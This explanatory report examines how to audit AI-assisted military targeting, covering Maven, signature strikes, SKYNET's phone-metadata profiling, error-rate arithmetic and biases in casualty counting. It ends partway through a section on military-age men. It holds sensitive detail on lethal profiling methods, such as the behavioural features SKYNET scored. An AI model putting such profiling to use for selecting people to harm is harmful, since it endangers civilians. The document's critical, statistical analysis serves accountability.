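# Auditing AI-assisted military targeting: signature strikes, disputed casualty counts and the measurement of error

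## Pattern-based targeting, machine learning and what counts as an error

Pattern-based targeting means choosing whom or what to attack because observed behaviour or other data matches a profile of an enemy. The profile can be crude, such as armed men travelling in convoy at night, or statistical, learned by a computer from thousands of examples. Armed forces used profiles long before they had machine learning, but since about 2017 software has taken over much of the search for matches. In AI-assisted targeting, machine learning detects, scores, ranks or recommends targets, and a person approves the attack.

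Official accounts of AI-assisted targeting tend to report its speed and volume rather than its accuracy. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), chief digital and AI officer of the US Defense Department (which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War), told a congressional subcommittee that Maven, the main American system, had helped US forces strike upwards of 13,000 targets in Iran and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". This is about as authoritative an account as the public gets, but its only remark on accuracy is that AI can sift data faster "and often more accurately" than an analyst alone, and it gives no figure. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That doesn't prove that the AI increased harm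 or made targeting less accurate, but neither the speed of targeting nor the number of targets struck shows how accurate the strikes were.

### From finding a target to assessing the strike

American doctrine breaks an attack on a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means noticing a possible target, such as a truck on drone video with the outline of a missile launcher. Fixing means establishing where it is and, usually with a second sensor, what it is. Tracking means keeping it in view while it moves or while people decide what to do. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to anyone nearby, check the law and the rules of engagement, and take the proposal to a commander with the authority to approve it. Engaging is the strike itself, and assessing means examining what it did. Attacks on fixed sites such as bunkers proceed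 more slowly and start from a list that staff have built and vetted in advance, but they require the same judgements.

Most identification happens in the find and fix steps, and the people who later choose the weapon or fly the aircraft generally take the result as given, so an early mistake can carry through to the strike. Assessment won't necessarily catch the mistake either. It usually checks whether the weapon hit its aim point and did enough damage, so that commanders know whether to strike again, and a direct hit on the wrong house can pass that check.

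The way an attacker identifies people also determines what counts as an error. In a personality strike the target is a named individual, so there is a definite claim to check afterwards, which is that he was at the place that was hit. Often the attacker has been tracking his phone, which someone else may have been carrying. In a signature strike, a method the CIA used heavily in Pakistan, the attacker doesn't know who the people are and targets them for their pattern of behaviour. Anyone checking the strike has to find out who the dead were, and then decide whether people of that sort were lawful targets.

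### Where machine learning enters

In military targeting, "AI" refers to several different kinds of software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military systems by task because a criticism of one kind may not apply to another.

The main tool for finding and fixing targets is computer vision, models that recognise objects in images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how these models label possible targets in live satellite or drone video, which appear inside a yellow box on the analyst's screen for a person to confirm. The models make the usual mistakes of image recognition, such as labelling a water tanker "fuel".

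Data fusion puts radar, imagery, intercepted communications and documents on a single map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time just getting the data together. The risk is that software can link correct inputs wrongly, for example by attaching an intercepted call to the neighbouring house or an old record to a new photograph.

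Other models score each person in a dataset by how closely their calls, contacts and movements resemble those of known members of an armed group. The score is in effect a numerical version of the profile used in a signature strike. Public descriptions of Maven are mostly about objects and places, and the best-known accounts of scoring people come from Israel's war in Gaza.

Later, in the "target" step, a recommendation algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons. In the Defense Department's public demonstrations, Maven compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An error here could mean using too large a bomb on a correctly identified building.

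Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were added last. They answer analysts' questions in ordinary English, summarise reports and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* stressed that the language model sat on top of existing software and couldn't fire anything, but it can still influence which targets are attacked. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can ask the combined system to list radar stations or senior officers, rank them by strategic importance and, after an attack, review the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

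Language models also make their own kinds of errors. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute recounts a case from the Israeli military in which a model translating intercepted Arabic took a word like "payment" for "payload", which put people on a target list before someone caught the mistake. Khlaaf's broader worry is that militaries chain these models together, so that each inherits the flaws of the one before. If four stages were each right 95 times in 100 and their mistakes were independent, all four would be right only about 81 times in 100. This estimate is pessimistic because a second sensor or an alert analyst can also correct the first model's mistakes. Whether these corrections outweigh the accumulated errors depends on how independent the checks are, and an analyst who has already seen the system mark a target is not checking it independently.

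### Maven as it stands

The Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place. "Maven" now refers to a broad programme centred on Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System. The department's intelligence office controlled Maven first, and from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Chief Digital and AI Office shared control. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered oversight of the platform moved to the Chief Digital and AI Office alone, with contracts running through an existing Army agreement (DefenseScoop, 2026). The office that runs Maven therefore also reports to Congress on how well it works.

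The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to a senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

The system is usually said to have 179 data feeds, a figure the journalist Katrina Manson reported for US Central Command's version in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), Manson said the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. These are targets the system can process, not targets struck. The 13,000 strikes on Iran took 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day, although there were more than 1,000 on the first day alone.

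Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports another figure from Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer: planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is about 14 seconds of planning per strike. Other people presumably review the plan, but Sankar doesn't say how long they get. He also rejected the idea that AI picks the targets, which is fair if picking means approving. But software increasingly determines which nominations (people, objects or places put forward as possible targets, whether or not anyone later strikes them) a commander sees.

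The language model inside Maven has changed within the year. It had been Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. Anthropic then refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk. In May the department signed agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). By September the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, had said that Maven switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Sankar said in October that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that users who build applications choose among them.

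Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, think it is still unclear whether the department has found an adequate replacement, though the reports of trouble they link to date from March. Officials' evidence that the change went well is also thin. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but neither remark shows whether the answers were right.

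### Who may be attacked, and how sure the attacker must be

Whether a death counts as an error depends first on whom the law allows an attacker to kill. In a war between states, combatants are roughly the members of the armed forces other than medical and religious staff. The enemy may attack them at any time unless they have surrendered or are too wounded or sick to fight. Everyone else is a civilian, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian. The United States never ratified that protocol, but its law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023.

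Direct participation in hostilities is the hard category to apply. Guidance issued by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 sets three conditions, all of which must be met. The act must be likely to hurt the enemy's military operations or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. The harm must follow directly from the act, and the act must be designed to help one side against another. Firing at a patrol or driving ammunition to fighters at the front qualifies, but growing their food doesn't. In wars against armed groups, the Red Cross treats a group's members as targetable at all times only if their continuing job is to fight. The United States also includes people who are functionally part of the group, whatever they do in it. Two officers applying these different standards could agree on every fact in the same footage and still report different numbers of civilians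 killed.

US rules of engagement have commonly required "reasonable certainty" that the object of an attack is a legitimate military target. In 2013 the Obama administration set a stricter rule for strikes outside active war zones: near certainty that the target is present, and near certainty that the strike will not kill or injure civilians. In 2017 the first Trump administration relaxed the requirement for the target's presence to reasonable certainty. Neither standard is defined numerically. If, hypothetically, reasonable certainty meant 90 percent, and a force with well-calibrated confidence made 1,000 strikes that each only just met that threshold, about 100 of them would hit the wrong target without breaking the rule.

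### Four kinds of error

Misidentification is mistaking a civilian or a civilian object for a military target, as when a farmer's shovel looks like a rifle from 15,000 feet. Collateral harm is death or injury to civilians, or damage to civilian objects, near a correctly identified target. It is hard to classify as an error, because the law permits it unless the expected harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. If a commander expected a strike to kill two civilians, two died, and that number was not excessive, the commander made no mistake under this rule. If the commander expected no civilian deaths, at least the estimate was wrong.

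An attacker with outdated or wrong location data may read every image correctly and still send a missile to a place that stopped being a military site years ago, as seems to have happened at a school in Minab, Iran. Weapon failure is the simplest kind of error. The target and coordinates are right, but the guidance fails or the bomb falls short.

These categories overlap. A strike based on a stale record usually counts as misidentification too, because somebody has taken a civilian building for a military one. Recording the cause is still useful because the remedies have little in common. A better vision model doesn't correct an outdated database, and may only help a force work through the old entries faster.

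Whether a strike counts as an error depends on the definition used, as a hypothetical case shows. A vision model flags a van outside a workshop as one being loaded with rockets, and an analyst agrees. The commander expects that one bystander may die, judges that acceptable, and approves the strike. The missile hits the van as intended, but the crates being loaded hold onions. The strike kills an armed insurgent in the passenger seat, the driver who delivers the group's food, and a girl in a doorway.

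On the American view of membership, the driver was arguably part of the group and the girl was foreseen collateral harm, so an official counting people wrongly killed could count none. On the Red Cross view, the driver was also a civilian, so two civilians died where the commander had expected one. Under a rule requiring near certainty that no civilian will be harmed, the commander should not have approved the strike, whatever the driver's status. The model was wrong about the rockets, even though the van it flagged happened to have a lawful target inside.

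### What an audit can examine

Part of that disagreement is about what to audit. An audit is a systematic check of decisions and outcomes against a stated standard, done by people who did not make the decisions. It can examine the model, the human decision, the outcome of the strike or the institution behind all of them, and a pass on one is little evidence that the others would pass.

Testers audit a model by running it on images whose contents they already know and counting its mistakes, as the Defense Department has done with Maven. The result applies to that version of the model on that type of image. Now that Maven's users can switch between language models, an auditor would also need a log of which model produced each answer.

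Auditing the human decision means asking what the approver knew at the time, how long they had, and whether they could realistically have refused. The law also judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, without hindsight, so a decision can be sound even if it ends in a massacre, or reckless even if it turns out fine. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic of the software and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. An auditor could not learn this from casualty figures alone and would need to see what was on the screen, including the nominations that people turned down.

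The outcome is who was there and who died. Auditing it requires ground truth, the facts against which to check the targeting judgement, and these usually lie in a place the attacker doesn't control. An outcome audit can detect a wrongful death whatever caused it. In the onion case it would find the girl and the driver, but it might well miss the bad label.

Auditing the institution means examining who keeps the target database current, how many nominations each reviewer has to get through in a shift, whether reports of civilian deaths lead to an inquiry, and whether anything changes afterwards. It also means examining what the military logs and who can read the logs, because outsiders need those records to verify whether a given target began as an AI recommendation. Khlaaf complains that they can't verify this for recent strikes.

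## How a targeting error rate is calculated, and why strikes seldom supply the data

Even with complete logs, an auditor would still have to choose the numerator and denominator of the error rate. Depending on that choice, the same system can have a correctly calculated error rate of 5 percent or 85 percent on the same data.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose 100,000 people live in a district and 1,000 of them are fighters. Software scores each person on their calls and movements and flags anyone above a threshold. It catches 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

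| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Civilians | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged people who really are fighters:

precision = fighters flagged ÷ everyone flagged = 900 ÷ 5,850 ≈ 15%

Recall is the share of the fighters that the software finds:

recall = fighters flagged ÷ all fighters = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%

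The false positive rate is the share of civilians whom it wrongly flags:

false positive rate = civilians flagged ÷ all civilians = 4,950 ÷ 99,000 = 5%

An official could truthfully report the 5 percent figure even though 85 percent of the people on the list were civilians. Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all judgements that are correct, is even less useful. The software gets about 95 percent of people right, but a program that flagged nobody would get 99 percent right. A bare figure, such as the 10 percent error rate that journalists reported for Israel's Lavender system, therefore means little unless we know what it is a percentage of.

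Precision is low here because civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1, and a small share of a very large group is still a lot of people. The proportion of fighters in the population is the base rate. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives a formula for its effect. Dividing recall by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the software flags a fighter than a civilian. Here it is 90 ÷ 5, or 18. Then:

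odds that a flag is right = likelihood ratio × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) = 18 × 1/99

Those odds are 18 to 99, a probability of 15 percent again. At a base rate of 1 percent, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time and 891 to be right nine times in ten. Pollanen writes about the software that American courts use to predict violent re-offending, whose likelihood ratios run from about 2 to 6. But the arithmetic holds for any yes-or-no judgement, including that of an analyst who watches drone video without software.

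Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores so that a score of 80 percent is right 80 percent of the time doesn't help, because it leaves everyone in the same order. A stricter threshold can help, though it misses more fighters. Searching a smaller group can also help. In a camp where one person in ten is a fighter, 67 percent of the same software's flags would be correct. Independent evidence helps too. If an analyst with the same error rates as the software independently judged all 5,850 flags, 810 fighters and about 248 civilians would remain, and precision would rise to 77 percent. Precision would stay at 15 percent if the analyst simply accepted the software's flags.

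Heavier surveillance can lower precision. Pollanen models two groups with the same rate of violence, one of which the police watch more closely, so that its innocent members accumulate more recorded "risk factors". The best precision that a tool using these factors can reach is lower for the watched group. The model is deliberately simple, and the gap narrows if offenders in the watched group also accumulate more risk factors. Something similar could plausibly happen under a drone that circles one valley for months. If the false positive rate there rose from 5 to 15 percent, precision in the example would fall from 15 percent to under 6.

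### SKYNET

The best public example of a force measuring the accuracy of its own profile is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that scored Pakistani phone users as possible al-Qaeda couriers. Most of what outsiders know about its accuracy comes from The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), 20 leaked slides dated June 2012.

The analysts started with seven phone identities they believed belonged to couriers. From phone metadata (calls, times and locations, not what anyone said) they computed 80 features of each phone's behaviour. They then searched for similar behaviour among about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. According to a second SKYNET deck published by The Intercept, the behaviours of interest included taking only incoming calls, swapping SIM cards often and switching the phone off often.

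To test the method, the analysts held out each of the seven couriers in turn, trained the software to tell the other six from ordinary Pakistanis, and checked how highly the held-out courier scored. A sample of 100,000 random phones represented innocent people. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, a simple comparison with the average courier wrongly flagged 20 percent of the random phones, or 43 percent when it used only outgoing activity. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, wrongly flagged 0.18 percent. The rate fell to 0.008 percent when the analysts added training examples from phones in intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

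Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) applied the higher false positive rate, 0.18 percent, to the whole population of 55 million and got about 99,000 people. The lower rate gives 4,400. Precision can't be calculated from either number because nobody knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the software would have caught 500, and precision would have been about 0.5 percent at the higher rate and 10 percent at the lower. Nine in ten flags would therefore have been wrong even at the lower rate, which implies a likelihood ratio of 6,250, more than a thousand times that of the court tools.

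The rates are uncertain. A false alarm rate of 0.008 percent means eight phones out of 100,000, so one or two unidentified couriers in the random sample would noticeably inflate it. Seven couriers are also too few to measure recall precisely. If a detector finds four of the seven, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all couriers it would find runs from about 18 to 90 percent.

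Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism, which Nextgov quotes from Ars Technica. Ball said there were very few known terrorists to train and test on, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment of the fit was "completely bullshit". That condition doesn't quite hold for the couriers, because the analysts left each one out of training before scoring it. But they did not make clear whether they had also trained on the random phones they used to measure false alarms. If they had, Ball's objection applies to the headline figure, because a random forest can more or less memorise its training examples. The seven couriers also worked for the same senior leadership, so finding the seventh from the other six is weak evidence that the method would find couriers working for anyone else.

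Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that the reports had not shown whether, or how, SKYNET fed into decisions about whom to strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argues that SKYNET alone probably didn't select targets, and that metadata analysis was more likely one of several sources available to analysts and commanders. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), a summary of the second deck, supports this, since it lists "analytic triage" as a separate process from the automated analysis. This is a good reply to the charge that a score killed thousands of people, but it doesn't make the error rates sound, and an unreliable score can still do damage as one input among several if the people using it trust it.

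The analysts had one check beyond the seven couriers. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the NSA was collecting on them, when chance alone would have given fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. It shows that the software agreed with the agency's earlier suspicions, which is some evidence of accuracy but not ground truth. The top-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, whom the slide describes as a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan has denied it "absolutely", according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who often travels to conflict areas will move somewhat like a courier.

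### Selective labels

The analysts reported nothing about whether the other 479 phones belonged to couriers. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that people learn the truth only about the cases on which somebody acted. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will skip a hearing only if the judge releases him. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met the same problem while consulting for a small-loans company. Repayment records existed only for the loans that human officers had approved, so they could show where software was right to reject a loan the officers had approved, but not where it was right to approve one they had rejected.

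After a strike, the attacker may learn something about the people it hit. It seldom learns about nominated targets a commander rejected, and almost never about fighters nobody flagged. So strike records can at best give the precision of the strikes, not recall or the false positive rate, which also depend on people who weren't attacked.

Strikes don't provide enough data to calculate even the software's precision. Suppose it nominates 1,000 people, and commanders who have also seen live video approve strikes on 400 of them. Investigators then establish the truth about all 400 (a generous assumption) and find that 360 were fighters. The strikes had a precision of 90 percent. The software's precision could be anything from 36 to 96 percent, because the 600 people who were not struck might all have been civilians or all have been fighters. D'Amour similarly describes how uncertainty about lending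 software grows with the share of applicants whom the software would have accepted but loan officers refused.

An auditor can calculate a single error rate by assuming that the rejected nominations were like the approved ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for this. Among cases with identical recorded data, the decision to act must be as good as random, and each case must have had some chance of going either way. The assumption fails when the decision-maker sees things that nobody recorded, and the data then give only a range. Commanders are there to notice what the software missed, and the better they do this, the less the struck targets resemble the rejected ones.

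Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, get further with an experiment in which a person makes every decision but receives AI advice on only a random selection of cases. Analysts can then calculate how much the advice changed people's error rate, even though the outcomes of some cases stay hidden. For the software alone, they can still calculate only a range. The method assumes that one decision doesn't affect the outcome of other cases, which is reasonable for bail but looks doubtful in war, where a strike on one house makes the neighbours move and change their phones. It also needs reliable outcome data for the cases on which people did act, which a court has in its files.

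In one respect, errors are easier to measure in targeting than in bail decisions, because a man is or isn't a fighter whatever the commander decides, whereas a defendant can skip a hearing only if he is released. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) makes a similar distinction between outcomes that depend on the decision and labels that don't. A force could therefore keep watching a random sample of the people it chose not to strike and try to find out who they were. This would take drone hours that commanders probably want for the next target, but it would often work better than examining the people who were struck, because a strike tends to destroy the phones, papers and bodies that would have identified them.

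### Verification bias

Investigators don't look equally hard at all the strikes that did happen. Verification bias arises when somebody checks only some of the cases, and the reason for choosing them has to do with the answer. Militaries mostly investigate a strike after a report of harm. Suppose 150 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target. Survivors or journalists report 40 percent of these, which makes 60, and officials accept a quarter of the reports, which makes 15:

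recorded error rate = true error rate × share reported × share accepted = 15% × 40% × 25% = 1.5%

Officials can assess each report in good faith by their own standard of proof and still calculate an error rate that is a tenth of the true one.

A quarter is not an extreme figure. Common Dreams reports that the US-led Coalition against Islamic State accepted 342 incidents of civilian harm, while the monitoring group Airwars counted 1,525, so the Coalition's count was 22 percent of Airwars's. Neither count is ground truth, and many of those incidents were presumably collateral harm, not misidentification. Some reports are also false, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that officials are in denial. But the Coalition's way of checking reports would have kept its count down whatever the truth was. Chris Woods, who ran Airwars, told Euronews in 2018 that the Coalition had yet to assess half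 of all allegations. The Coalition also generally acknowledged only harm that it had directly observed, and people who die under a collapsing roof are mostly invisible from the air.

Outsiders sometimes had to supply the evidence needed to check a strike. After reports of deaths at several sites in Tabaqa, Syria, on 21 March 2017, the Coalition asked Airwars where the sites were, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022). Airwars sent exact coordinates for most of them, along with annotated satellite images. The Coalition then found three matching strikes in its database and judged that two had harmed civilians, with one death and one injury. Local reports gave far higher numbers. Without the coordinates, the Coalition would presumably have recorded no civilian casualties from these strikes.

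The recorded error rate can rise while the true rate falls. If the true rate fell from 15 to 10 percent while better phone coverage doubled the share of errors that people reported, from 10 to 20 percent, the recorded rate would rise from 1.5 to 2 percent. The recorded rate could also fall when the true rate has not, if software speeds up a campaign so that each investigator has more strikes to cover and fewer reports are assessed. An auditor avoids the problem by checking a random sample of strikes, whether or not anyone has complained.

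### Label contamination

Unrecorded errors do further harm when officials record the unidentified dead as enemies and somebody later uses those records to train or test a model. This is called label contamination. According to Just Security, officials had classed the vast majority of the people killed as "unknown" in records of US drone strikes. That label is honest, but contamination occurs when a database has only two categories, enemy and civilian, and a clerk or a script reclassifies the unknowns as enemies.

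Suppose each of the same 1,000 strikes had one target, and that 850 of the targets were fighters and 150 were civilians. Officials corrected only 15 entries, so the database lists 985 enemies, of whom 135 were civilians. A new model that reproduces every past decision scores 98.5 percent precision and 100 percent recall against this database. A better model that approves only the 850 fighters scores 100 percent precision but only 86 percent recall, because the 135 civilians recorded as enemies count as misses. An official who wanted to find as many enemies as possible might well keep the worse model.

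A larger dataset doesn't fix this, because the extra records contain the same mistake. Holding some records back for testing, which Ball complained had not been done, doesn't fix it either, because those records have the same wrong labels. SKYNET's extra training data carried a milder version of the risk. If an analyst wrote "courier" in a report on somebody who turned out not to be one, the keyword search would still pick up that person's phone. Correcting the labels requires establishing who a sample of the dead were, using evidence from outside the original targeting file.

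### Estimating the errors that nobody recorded

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many incidents are missing from every record. Biologists developed it for counting fish and other animals, and statisticians now use it for war deaths. Suppose a monitoring group holds the 60 reported incidents from the example above, and a hospital's files separately contain 50 incidents, of which 20 are also on the monitors' list. The monitors caught 20 of the hospital's 50, or 40 percent. If they caught 40 percent of everything, and they caught 60, there must have been about 150 in all:

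total ≈ list A × list B ÷ incidents on both = 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

The two lists together name 90 different incidents, so about 60 of the estimated 150 are on neither. For 1,000 strikes, that implies an error rate of 15 percent, compared with 9 percent from the merged lists alone. In practice the lists would contain incidents of civilian harm, and somebody would still have to separate misidentifications from collateral harm. The total also covers every kind of strike. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* describes a capture-recapture estimate of deaths from traumatic injury in the first nine months of the Gaza war, and an estimate like that can't separate the targets that software nominated from the rest.

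The formula rests on assumptions that *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle, 2019) calls unrealistic for war deaths. Appearing on one list must not change an incident's chance of appearing on the other, and every incident must have the same chance of getting onto a given list. Both lists must also cover the same population, and the records must be matched correctly.

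In the experience of researchers who compare casualty lists, whether a death gets recorded depends mostly on whether survivors trust the people asking and whether those people can reach them. In Guatemala, one list came from interviews in Catholic communities and another from organisations close to the political left, and witnesses who talked to one tended not to talk to the other. That makes the overlap between the lists too small and the estimated death toll too high. In Peru, non-governmental organisations tended to record the victims of the armed forces and miss those of the Shining Path guerrillas.

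More often the lists overlap too much. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) found this in most pairs of lists from five countries. A well-known victim killed in a city in daylight gets onto every list, while a poor one killed at night in a village may get onto none, so the overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are. Lists can also share a source. Two of those used in *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* drew on social media.

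Lum and Ball correct for this by multiplying the estimated number of missing incidents by an odds ratio, which measures how much being on one list raises the odds of being on the other. In the example, an odds ratio of 2 would double the missing incidents from 60 to 120 and raise the total to 210. Lum and Ball couldn't estimate the odds ratio from two lists alone, so they borrowed values from the five countries and applied them to killings by American police. They estimated about 10,000 deaths over eight years, compared with the government's two-list estimate of 7,427. The correction is reliable only if American records depend on each other in roughly the way that Colombian or Syrian ones do.

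Errors in matching the two lists also change the estimate. If clerks miss 5 of the 20 true matches in the example, the estimate rises to 200, and if they make 5 false matches, it falls to 120. *Wikileaks War Data Reveal Underreporting of Iraqi Civilian Casualties* (Benetech, 2010) proposed the two-list formula for Iraq, using leaked US military logs and the Iraq Body Count project's tally, which was built largely from press reports. But many of the records had no names, and HRDAG's *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count* discusses errors in both directions, with one death entered twice or several deaths merged into one.

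Casualty lists are also more likely to miss small incidents. Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) estimated that the logs contained 15,000 civilian deaths that the project hadn't known about, most of them from incidents that killed one to three people. Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, likewise found that events with many dead were far more likely to be detected. A drone strike that wrongly kills one man on a rural road is therefore the kind of error most likely to be missing from the lists.

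With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them, but they still have to assume something about the incidents that are on no list. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption, using four lists from the 1999 Kosovo war that together named 4,400 dead. Assuming that two of the lists, both built from refugee interviews, were independent of each other gave an estimate of 9,691 deaths. The original analysis made a more abstract assumption about how all four lists interact, which gave 16,941, with a confidence interval from about 5,300 to 28,600.

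Further analysis of the same lists could not settle which assumption is right, because the two assumptions differ only in what they imply about the people nobody recorded. The authors prefer the lower figure because the two groups of interviewers worked in similar places and made no effort to include or avoid each other's witnesses. But a moderate dependence between those two groups' lists would raise that figure to nearly 13,000. They advise against publishing any estimate for a war in which nobody can defend such an assumption.

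## The record of signature strikes

American forces attacked people for fitting a profile long before the term "signature strike" was in use. *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, Zenko's 2012 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Colin Powell's account of Vietnam, where helicopter crews watched for any "military-age male". If a peasant looked suspicious, the pilot fired in front of him, and if the man moved, the pilot took this as evidence of hostile intent and fired at him. Most people move when someone fires near them, so movement was weak evidence that the man was an enemy.

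Zenko also argues that the first American targeted killing by drone, in Yemen in November 2002, was a signature strike. It looks more like a personality strike, because an NSA analyst had recognised the voice of Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner, on a phone in the car. But the missile also killed five other men, including an American citizen the CIA did not know was there. An unnamed official said they wouldn't have fired if the women in the group hadn't got into another vehicle, so being a man in that car was apparently enough to make someone a target.

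### Pakistan from 2008

The CIA began regularly using signature strikes in Pakistan in early 2008. Until then, operators had to confirm a suspected militant leader's identity before attacking. Under the new rule, which the New York Times reported that February, they could hit convoys that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run if they judged the risk to civilians low. President Bush loosened the rule again that summer. An official in his administration described the result as a sort of "reasonable man" standard: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

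The government has never published a list of the signatures, so outsiders know them only from scattered descriptions. The journalist Steve Coll, quoted in The Intercept in 2014, wrote of armed men of military age who were engaged in or associated with suspicious activity. *Why the U.S. Doesn’t Always Know Who It’s Killing in Drone Strikes* (Childress and Boghani, 2015) repeats a joke that a senior official told the Times, that "three guys doing jumping jacks" could pass for a terrorist training camp. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) treats the joke almost as fact, giving jumping jacks at an apparent camp as an example of what the United States was willing to strike. The remark is better evidence of what worried some State Department officials than of any rule.

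None of these descriptions comes with an estimate of how often people who aren't fighters show the same pattern. In Pakistan's tribal areas, where many men owned rifles, carrying one can't have been strong evidence that a man was a fighter. Driving in a convoy is weak evidence too. In 2013 a strike in Yemen hit a wedding procession and killed 12 people. American officials said it was aimed at "dangerous" al-Qaeda militants.

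Raman and colleagues divide the decision to fire into two stages. In the first, analysts gather the reporting on a proposed target, and an intelligence officer presents it to a commander and vouches for the target's location and importance. The drone crew, who may have watched the place for a long time, can add what they have seen. The intelligence officer's judgement carries the most weight at this stage and the crew's the least. The second stage resembles the "target" step in military doctrine, in which staff estimate the harm to people nearby and seek approval. It includes a ceiling on expected civilian deaths. This process sounds more like military than CIA practice, and the CIA has not published its procedure for Pakistan.

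In a signature strike, analysts must first decide whether people's pattern of behavior means they are fighters. If the analysts class every man in a compound as a militant, the estimate of civilian deaths will be low and the ceiling on those deaths won't stop the strike. The collateral damage check therefore offers little protection against misidentification.

Barack Obama apparently approved signature strikes before he understood what they were. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, whose account Zenko relays, the CIA's deputy director told the president that the agency could see many military-age men associated with terrorist activity but didn't necessarily know who they were. Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me." He still let the practice continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he authorised it in Yemen.

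In public, officials defended only strikes on known individuals. When asked about signature strikes in April 2012, John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, answered that he had been speaking about targeted strikes. As a result, there is no official count of each kind of strike. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller wrote in 2012 that signature strikes were the "vast majority" of American drone attacks. He may be right, but he was relying on what officials had told reporters.

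In 2014 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom that tracked the strikes, reported that available records identified fewer than 4 percent of the dead as named members of al-Qaeda. The figure is hard to reconcile with Secretary of State John Kerry's claim that the United States fired only at "confirmed terrorist targets at the highest level". It is much weaker evidence of how many civilians were killed, because the CIA was also attacking the Taliban and other groups, and because the 4 percent excludes fighters whose names nobody recorded.

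### Military-age men

In May 2012 the New York Times reported, citing several administration officials, that the government "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or in the company of a senior al-Qaeda operative, were "probably up to no good".

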